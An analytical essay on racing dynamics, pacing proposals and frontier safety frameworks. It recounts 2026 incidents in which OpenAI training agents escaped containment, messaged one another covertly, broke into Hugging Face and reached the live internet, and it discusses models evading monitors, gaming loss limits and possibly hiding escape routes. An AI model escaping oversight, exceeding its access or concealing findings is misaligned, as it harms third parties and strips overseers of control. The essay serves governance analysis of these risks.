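A funder who is unsure which facts or values to act on can use *worldview diversification*, which means giving a share of the budget to each of several outlooks they find plausible. Suppose a funder is 90% confident that only people alive now matter and that health charities help them most. They put the other 10% of their confidence in a view on which future generations matter too, and preventing extinction does 100 times as much good per dollar as health care. Averaged over the two views, preventing extinction does at least ten times as much good per dollar, so a funder who maximised expected value would give it the whole budget. A funder who diversified would still fund health care, and would avoid spending the whole budget on a view they think is probably wrong.

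The same approach works for factual disputes. If Christiano is right that researchers can study alignment failures in weaker models, research on current models is a good investment. If Yudkowsky is right that the worst faults will appear only in far more capable systems, funding efforts to slow AI down would be better. Another commenter on Ord's essay thinks too much of the existing effort goes to solving alignment and too little to gaining time.

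Funding present and future people from separate budgets does not make the risks to them independent. Extinction would kill the health charity's patients as well as prevent future generations, so even a funder who cares only about people alive now has reason to spend money on preventing it.

### Financial hedges

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) treats shares in AI companies as partial insurance for people who could lose their income to AI. In its model, a 1% chance of a sudden AI-driven upheaval makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. The insurance is incomplete, partly because investors cannot buy some of the businesses that would gain most. A household that cannot protect itself may therefore reasonably want to block AI development, even when it would do society more good than harm.

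*Mission hedging* is a similar strategy for charities. Brigitte Roth Tran argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a foundation may do more good by investing in a company whose activities it opposes. If those activities increase, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when it most needs it.

Suppose an AI safety charity has 100 to invest. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each unit of money does 3 units of good if it is fast and 1 if it is slow. A diversified fund grows to 110 either way, which does an average of 220 units of good. AI shares grow to 160 if progress is fast and fall to 50 if it is slow. They average only 105, but they do an average of 265 units of good because more of the money arrives when it is most useful. If the shares' returns were unrelated to AI progress, they would do an average of 210, less than the diversified fund.

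The strategy therefore needs a strong correlation between the investment and AI progress. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, an essay based on data up to April 2022, found little sign of one. Shares in chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, hardly more than the 0.15 for the US stock market as a whole. The essay puts the best achievable correlation at about 0.5, and finds that a charity would usually do better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The data predate the boom in AI shares, so the correlation may now be higher. Buying the shares might also help AI companies grow, and *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* warns that the strategy ties a donor's money to one cause.

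No hedge can compensate for ruin. Suppose someone offered the developer in the running example a contract that paid 1,000 if the system turned out to be unsafe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect, and the loss would still be 1,000. A smaller catastrophe could also leave the contract unpaid, because an insurer relies on only a few customers making claims at a time and goes bankrupt if they all claim at once.

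A mission hedge can still help if the shares rise early enough for the charity to sell them, hire researchers and act on what they find before the event. That might be possible if AI progress sped up over five years. If the first clear sign of danger came a month before an AI could take over, the charity might have plenty of money but could not finish research that takes years.

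## When a rival can trigger the event first

A developer that waits or releases its system in stages controls only its own system. If a rival is close to building a similar one, the rival may cause the catastrophe while the developer is still testing. The developer then suffers the same loss as if it had caused the catastrophe itself. If the rival's system is safe, the rival takes the reward.

In the running example, with a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, testing first was worth +51 and going ahead untested was worth −10. Suppose a rival may go ahead during the test with an untested system that is just as likely to be unsafe. If the rival does, the developer gets nothing from a safe outcome and has a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which is worth −100. Each percentage point added to the chance of being overtaken lowers the value of testing by about 1.5. At 34%, testing is worth nothing.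 Above 40%, the developer would do better to skip the test and go first, even though it expects to lose 10 by doing so.

### Tan's option game

In December 2025 David Tan published a model of this problem, which he later revised and retitled. Two equally able players can each release a very powerful AI at any time, and the first release ends the game. Going first is worth *L* and coming second is worth *F*:

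*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*V* is the value of a safe system, *S* is the share of it that goes to the slower player, and π is the chance that the system is safe. *D* is what a catastrophe costs each player, and *I* is the cost of going first. Both lines contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, because a catastrophe hits both players whoever caused it. When a player compares leading with following, that loss cancels out:

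*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

A player therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however bad the catastrophe would be. Leading has a positive expected value only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this region, both players rush to release a system even though each expects to lose by doing so.

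In the running example, *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and π is 0.9. Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and the developers have already paid for their systems, so *I* is 0. Leading is then worth −10 and following is worth −100. The players race for any prize above zero, even though they expect a loss if the prize is below 111. A planner who counted both players' losses would proceed only for a prize of at least 222. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the players would still race for any prize above zero, but they would expect a loss on any prize below 1,111.

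Time spent on safety research does raise π in Tan's model. The players don't take that time, because each fears coming second.

### Two developers who could both wait

Tan compares leading only with following. The table below adds the possibility that both developers hold back. If both go ahead, each is equally likely to be first.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −10 |
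| **A goes ahead** | A: −10, B: −100 | A: −55, B: −55 |

A should go ahead if B is going ahead, because −55 is better than −100, and wait if B is waiting. It can therefore be stable for both to go ahead or for both to wait, and which happens depends on what each developer expects of the other. A should go ahead only if it thinks the chance that B will is more than about 18%.

If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, A would have to be about 95% sure that B was going ahead before it made sense to join in. Tan's result holds for developers who are certain that the other will go ahead, but for developers in doubt, a worse catastrophe is a reason to wait. Tan also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In this table, though, a pause could work without changing the payoffs if it convinced each side that the other would very probably keep to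 it.

When the danger is smaller, trusting the rival to wait is no longer enough to make a developer wait. At a 5% chance that the system is unsafe, going ahead while the rival waits is worth +45 to the developer and −50 to the rival. Each would go ahead even if it were sure the other would wait, although together they would lose 5. The same is true whenever the chance is between about 4.8% and 9.1%. Safety work that cuts the danger from 10% to 5% could therefore make a pause harder to keep.

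### Liability and shared prizes

For cases like that, Tan proposes changing the payoffs by having a regulator penalize only the developer that releases an unsafe system. He finds that the penalty must be at least 2*D* for the race to stop where the planner would stop it, which is 2,000 in the running example. With that penalty and a 10% danger, leading is worth −210 and following is still worth −100, so neither developer wants to be first.

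Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody could collect. He therefore wants developers to hand over the money in advance and forfeit it if they release a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. This should cost much less than his formula implies, because a developer that is certain to forfeit 200 has as much reason to hold back as one with a 10% chance of losing 2,000. But someone would still have to decide which systems to certify, using tests that pass some unsafe ones.

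His other remedy is to guarantee the slower player part of the prize, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits. If going first has no downside, only an equal split completely removes the advantage of leading.

### How far the assumptions matter

Tan's players are risk neutral, meaning they care only about expected value. Few people would treat a 10% chance of extinction that way. But fear of ruin makes a difference only when both developers might wait. A developer that fears ruin but is sure its rival will go ahead still has reason to go first, because ruin is equally likely either way and the leader wins the prize if all goes well.

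The winner-takes-all prize accounts for more of the incentive to go first. If the slower developer still got 40% of the prize, going first would improve a developer's position by 18 instead of 90. AI companies now sell competing models side by side, so releasing second has not meant losing everything. But Tan has in mind a system that gives its owner lasting dominance over everyone else, and people disagree about whether any system will do that.

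Tan also considers a developer who believes its own system is safer than its rival's, putting the danger at 10% for its own and 15% for the rival's. The advantage of leading then rises from 90 to 140. It would rise to 590 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad, so developers who expect a worse catastrophe have a stronger reason to hurry. Rival developers can each believe that their own system is the safer one. Tan says Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all justified moving fast in this way. Amodei rejects that reading of Anthropic's strategy. He says the company aims to show that careful practices are possible so that rivals copy them, though he admits that leading the field also accelerates it.

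Tan claims that smaller disasters will not stop the race. A "warning shot" may persuade both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but that harm still cancels out of their decisions. The warning might even speed up a player who trusts only itself. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments impose liability or share out the prize.

One such incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, has already helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident changed what at least one leading developer was asking for, but this doesn't show that it changed how fast anyone was developing AI.

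### Racing by cutting corners

Tan's players choose when to release a system, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill level and picks a safety level from 0 to 1, equal to the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

Suppose two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster, and one is ahead by 0.2. If both know this, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without letting the other team overtake it by taking no care at all. A safety level of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If each team valued the other's success half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4, because the follower would rather see a careful leader win than win carelessly itself.

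Adding teams tends to make the race more dangerous because it narrows the leader's margin over the next team. More surprisingly, giving teams more information can also increase the danger. Suppose two teams are as hostile as in the first case, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skills, the leader's average margin is a third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

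This result differs from the two-by-two table, where learning about a rival helps, because the information is different. A developer that learns its rival *intends* to wait can wait too, but learning how *capable* the rival is may only help it decide how much safety work to skip. Tan notes a similar danger in monitoring, which can calm a race while everyone is far from finishing, but a laggard who sees that a rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

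### When the most optimistic estimate decides

A group can also act too soon without racing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning parties can each take a step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's value is the most likely to take it.

Suppose five developers each estimate the danger of the project in the running example. The true probability is 15%, which makes going ahead worth −65, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer has about a 12% chance of estimating the danger below the break-even probability of 9.1%, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of the five does. If they averaged their estimates and decided together, they would wrongly go ahead only about 0.4% of the time.

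The three philosophers suggest that such parties should talk before acting, defer to a group decision, or allow for the possibility that they are acting only because they are the most optimistic. Sensible bidders at an auction make the same allowance, because the winner has often overvalued the goods. Giving every developer a veto would reverse the problem, since the most pessimistic developer could then block the others.

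The curse is weaker if the developers share the same errors. If all five relied on one flawed safety test, their estimates would rise and fall together, and having five developers would be little worse than having one.

### Amodei's steps and principles

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's September essay sets out three steps towards it, which need not come strictly in order:

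1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Their work would include checking whether the company keeps its promises, reporting incidents, and examining both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In terms of the two-by-two table, the evaluators could make a rival think Anthropic is less likely to go ahead secretly. The other steps depend on more people. Some agreements between rival companies would be legally difficult, so Amodei thinks they need government support.

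In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors, and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. A law would help with the range of dangers in which each developer gains by going ahead even when the others wait, because it could penalize those who go ahead. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build AI first.

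### Limits tied to prediction loss

Limiting how fast AI advances requires a measure of progress, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed using prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki also wants developers to share rules for attacking one another's *safety cases* (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed).

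Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki's proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. The limit could not simply come from OpenAI's own chart, because the companies' losses are not comparable. Davidmanheim warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

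A shared test dataset would fix much of that, but a company could still make its model's score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. It would be harder to spot a developer lowering the probability its model gives to one correct token in every hundred from 50% to 0.1%. This would raise the average loss by about 0.06, enough to hide nearly five months of progress at the recent pace of OpenAI's models.

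Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar point in December. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, reports his view that companies could easily worsen a model's loss without weakening the model. His more serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a developer could stay within the limit and end up with a more dangerous model than the one the limit prevented.

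It is unclear how much such a limit would slow anyone down. Ivanov estimates from his study of open models that it could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. As with a pause, companies could also save up better methods and use them all at once when the limit ended, unless someone stole them first.

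Larsen and his co-authors would still welcome the limit, because a later rush of progress is a net harm only if it does more harm than the delay did good, and because companies could tighten a poor standard over time. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, provided the companies add limits on other kinds of training before relying on it.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to take, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might hide its ability to evade monitoring.

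In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than fail to count real capability work. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers to measure loss rather than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would not cover those gains.

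### What inspectors would have to check

| Proposal | What inspectors would need to see | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every large training run and every model in internal use | Keep some projects away from them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much research AI does, and how much faster progress is as a result | Describe the gains as ordinary engineering |
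| Limit on prediction loss | Results on a common dataset, along with training code and data | Worsen the score, or improve the model through reinforcement learning |
| Limit on computing for capability work | The purpose of each large use of computing power | Label capability work as safety or product work |
| Agreement between countries | Chips and data centres in each country, and what they are running | Train in a secret data centre |

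Most of these checks depend on the evaluators, whom Amodei calls the key to verifying any promise about pace. But evaluators give rivals little reassurance if they can't publish the problems they find. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic had this weakness. Publishing everything could also add to the danger, if Armstrong and his co-authors are right that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race riskier. The evaluators could avoid this by stating publicly whether a company had kept to a limit, while keeping its exact capabilities confidential.

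### Objections to pacing

The media scholar David Karpf objects that leading firms should not be setting their own pace. These firms have an obvious interest in the rules, since a limit just beyond the best current models would also restrain challengers and keep the leaders in front. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to give up their commercial position. His call for legislation and outside evaluators answers part of the objection. Pachocki's proposal is more vulnerable to it because, as Larsen and colleagues note, he names nobody to judge whether a company has complied.

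Another objection is that China, or some other country, would not comply. If a rival is certain to go ahead, Tan's reasoning applies in full and waiting alone is the worst choice in the table. But a country with a lead can slow down by less than that lead and still be first. Amodei relies on this when he argues for keeping American controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a bigger lead allows more caution but greater hostility allows less, and export controls could increase both the lead and the hostility. The objection therefore limits how long democratic countries could slow down without China, and theft of their models or methods would shorten that time.

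The most immediate obstacle has been the US government. In September 2026 President Trump refused to slow AI development, and companies may be unable to make the agreements in Amodei's second step without government help. The White House has been more willing to support checks and communication. Amodei welcomes its work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says a White House accord with the industry recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

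For now, a developer can still slow down on its own. In the running example, where the danger is 10%, slowing down is the better choice only while the developer believes its rival has less than about an 18% chance of going ahead. With five rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is already 23%.

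## How AI companies decide whether to start, stop or resume a training run

Twice in 2026, OpenAI slowed down without a promise from any rival to do the same. Both times it stopped work already under way, partly because its models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had written down years earlier what would make it stop. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents, but all three companies still leave much of the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

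### Rules and judgements

A company can set a rule in advance that names a condition and the action it will take, such as stopping a run if tests show that the model can attack well-protected systems unaided. It can instead leave both open until it has to decide. People deciding at that point will know more than people writing a rule in advance, but they may also have customers waiting and a competitor close behind.

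In the running example, a developer can go wrong either by committing to a threshold in advance or by deciding case by case. Suppose the chance that the system is unsafe is 12%. Going ahead is then worth −32, and a developer committed to the 9.1% threshold will refuse. A developer that has made no commitment and wants to meet a launch date might persuade itself to lower its estimate by a third, to 8%, at which going ahead seems to be worth +12. But if the value of a safe system has doubled to +200 since the committed developer wrote its rule, going ahead at 12% is worth +56, and the outdated rule still forbids it.

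Money already spent on a run also moves the threshold. Suppose the payoffs include a training bill of 40, and the developer has paid half of it when a test result arrives. Stopping now would mean a loss of 20 instead of 0, so the developer does better to continue if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10.9%. At 10%, it should refuse to start a run but finish one that is already half paid for. The 20 is gone either way, and finishing costs only another 20, while starting from scratch costs 40, so this isn't the sunk-cost fallacy. The same evidence is therefore less likely to stop a run halfway than to prevent it from starting. A developer that wants to keep to the 9.1% threshold for starting throughout the run has to make a binding commitment before it begins.

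### The three frameworks

METR first proposed written safety policies for frontier AI in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. Companies typically test for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after it. These tests require a model, so before a run starts a company has only forecasts, of which forecasts of behaviour are the least reliable.

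OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) ties training to test results most directly. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the framework required safeguards during development and committed OpenAI to pausing while it worked out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once contained a comparable promise to pause development if the company discovered certain capabilities, but Anthropic toned down that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The change is defensible because, in the two-developer table, a company that is sure its rival will go ahead does worse by waiting, and a promise to pause regardless would commit it to the worse choice. But outsiders can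 no longer predict what the company will do. Anthropic was stricter than its policy required when it withheld Mythos Preview two months later, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also calls for one before large-scale internal use. These conditions apply to using a model, so they would not by themselves stop a training run if the model reached the level halfway through.

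Requirements for what a company must show are therefore firmest after training and vaguest before it, and even the firm ones can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found that discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, and that companies often put off specifying what they will do. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors, whose job in other high-risk industries includes resisting commercial pressure.

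### What happened at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. It gave many of the agents in those runs no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they gained both by misusing an internal service that many of them shared. One of the models later drove the attack on Hugging Face during tests of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

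| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees signs of both |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access and contact with one another |
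| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the break-in. The late-May observations might have led to a much earlier alert, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or grasp what they meant. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the routes they knew of, and let the tests restart.

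The decision to resume rested on an estimate of how likely it was that the agents had found the route by accident, and nobody seems to have made that estimate explicit. Closing one route is enough if the agents stumbled on it, but agents that are looking for routes will look for another.

OpenAI later ran improved monitors over its old records and found that the problem had grown during training. In one run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

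Some of the pressure came from the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up. Before running such a test, a company could check for hopeless tasks or give agents an acceptable way to stop, and it could do either without forecasting how the model would behave.

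### The first pause

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 18 August, describes several stoppages with different scopes, whereas news reports described a two-week pause in training.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Some had resumed under new controls |
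| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | From 7 August | Many workloads still paused |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks | Pause over |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date | Still on hold |

OpenAI gave two reasons, the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The dates make the first more important for the two-week pause. If it was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August. OpenAI concluded only on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Earlier signs from Astra may have played a part, but the formal finding came too late to have started the pause. (The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not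 a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported, though it said the incident had made them more urgent.)

The restrictions of 7 August are a better example of a rule at work, because they applied to a model that had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI also read its rule strictly, acting as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, although the framework's duties begin only when a model reaches it. If its testers had put the chance that Astra was Critical at 30%, a company that required proof before stopping would have carried on, while one that required only serious doubt would have stopped. Choosing between those two standards of proof can matter more than improving the tests.

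During the pause, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training runs. It had long used ability as the main trigger, but it now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whereas in July someone had to notice a problem and argue for stopping.

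Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework that had just constrained it. There were good reasons to change the old version, which offered little protection against a research model that was never going on sale and broke out during a test. Still, a rule binds a company only weakly if the company can revise it whenever it becomes burdensome. Adding requirements about behaviour made OpenAI's rules stronger, but it will matter at least as much whether the rewrite keeps the duty to stop at Critical.

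OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. The lost time was modest by comparison. If the time horizons METR measures double every 131 days, stopping all work for two weeks would leave a company's models with horizons about 7% shorter than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI did not stop all work, but its largest run was on hold for more than two weeks, so that delay may have had a larger effect.

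### The escape of 20 September

By September OpenAI had a safety case for at least some of its training. On 20 September a model working on search tasks in a training run, using a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

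The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI's account of the failure concerns the first assumption, about network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

On 25 September, five days after the escape, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It must therefore have noticed the escape within five days, whereas in the earlier case the alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised access. Five days is still a long time to leave similar runs going if they depend on the same restrictions.

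An escape from one training run is evidence that others could escape too. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had been 90% confident that its containment was sound, and that a run has a 1% chance of escaping if the containment is sound and a 50% chance if it is leaky. Before the escape, any given run had about a 6% chance of getting out. After one escape, the probability that the containment is leaky rises from 10% to about 85%, and the next run has roughly a 42% chance of getting out. Stopping only the affected run would have made little sense because the other runs shared the same restrictions.

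Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, the agents had posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI's own report ties the pause to what happened on 20 September rather than to these incidents.

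OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system itself to look for other gaps. It resumed on 1 October, six days after announcing the wider pause, and planned to replace the affected run with a new one. This meant discarding some of the computation already done, but also that the new model would not inherit whatever the old one had learned from getting out. That was a sensible precaution, because training had reinforced the probing before July. OpenAI has since described pausing its training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

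The promise to resume only after checking was a fairly loose rule. A company can confirm that it has closed a particular gap but not that it has found all the others, so it has to decide how much searching is enough. Six days may have been plenty if the most capable models did the searching, or far too few if the remaining gaps were subtle.

OpenAI kept searching for gaps by having its strongest models attack the boundaries of its training environments. The models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. This is a much better way to learn about a gap than the one on 20 September, provided that the attacking models really try. A model could leave a route out of its report to keep it open for itself.

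By November OpenAI was training its models offline, with an automatic stop if monitoring detected that one had reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, also says that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. But in August OpenAI allowed up to 30 minutes to send an alert and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so people could still take up to an hour to give that instruction. The automatic stop avoids this delay, but only when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

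### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

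The initial guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's August statement has examples of what could go under each. Isolating the machines that run a model's code is a technical safeguard, and the duty to pause after 30 minutes is an operational practice. The search through old training records after the July attack was an investigation, and it found a pattern that a future safety case would have to address.

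*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. Training doesn't fit this description well, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, whereas an aircraft stays much the same while engineers argue about it. A company must either make an argument on the first day that covers models that don't exist yet, or renew the argument as the run goes on. OpenAI's phrase "before continuing" suggests renewal. A company could, for example, review the case after pretraining, when it knows the model's actual prediction loss, and again whenever cheating becomes more common.

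The September escape showed that OpenAI's safety case was wrong, but also that a written case is useful. Because OpenAI had stated that the model could not reach the live internet, a single connection was enough to refute the case, and nobody could claim afterwards that the risk had been acceptable all along. Unauthorised internet access had also occurred in May and June, but the people in charge were not monitoring any stated assumption that it contradicted.

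The other assumption, about monitoring, is harder to refute because nobody notices the escapes that the monitors miss. Nine detected escapes suggest about one missed escape if the monitors catch 90%, but about nine if they catch only half. The only way to tell which rate is right is to stage escapes and count how many the monitors catch, and even then a real escape may be of a kind that nobody thought to stage.

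A safety case also needs someone who can reject it. When the same company writes the case, judges it and pays for any delay, the argument about a rule and a launch date also applies to the case. Pachocki's suggestion that rival developers attack one another's cases would help if companies could agree to share them.

### Anthropic's delay and the debate over stronger models

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause, saying that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gives a reason to doubt this in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity evaluations and found similar incidents. Its models had not needed to break out, because a miscommunication had left their test environment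 with full internet access. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's models would have tried as hard as OpenAI's to escape, but they do show that Anthropic had missed the problem until it checked.

Anthropic once delayed the start of a pretraining run for security reasons. A developer loses the least by delaying before a run begins, because it has no half-trained model to abandon and, in the running example, it still faces the 9.1% threshold instead of the 10.9% it would face midway. Security also matters from the start of pretraining, because all later versions of the model build on the weights it produces. Someone who stole those weights could continue training the model without the safeguards the company had planned.

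In November 2026, staff at leading AI companies were debating whether to train stronger models at all. That question follows from the worry that systems smarter than their testers could trick them, because a test that such systems can fool doesn't change the estimated risk. Someone who puts that risk above 9.1% and expects no better test should refuse to start training.

Staff had also discussed the milder option of keeping the strongest models for internal use. The July attack is the best argument against relying on this option, because the model that drove the attack was an internal research model from the beginning and did its damage before OpenAI had decided to sell it. A company can avoid this risk by not training a model, but it then loses what it could have learned from studying the model, and a rival may train a similar one anyway.

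### Which approach each decision followed

| Decision | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restarts its hacking tests in July | Handicapping | It judged that the rebuilt service was safe enough |
| OpenAI stops risky research runs after the attack | Reacting | Models had already broken into another company |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Reacting, then waiting | The attack came first, but OpenAI used the time to test and strengthen its defences |
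| OpenAI restricts work on Astra on 7 August | Waiting | It could not rule out a dangerous ability, though Astra had attacked nobody |
| OpenAI holds its largest run and trains on a smaller scale | Staging | The smaller runs were to supply evidence for the larger one |
| OpenAI stops the September run and pauses wider work | Reacting | A model had reached the live internet |
| Anthropic delays a pretraining run | Waiting | It put security ahead of the start of training |
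| Staff debate whether to train stronger models | Handicapping | The answer depends on how likely such a model is to be unsafe |

OpenAI judged the risk informally. Its August statements explain at length why it was worried, but they give no probability that Astra or the next run would be unsafe. If OpenAI had put a number on the risk, it could have compared its estimate before 8 July with its estimate after 19 July and asked what it had missed.

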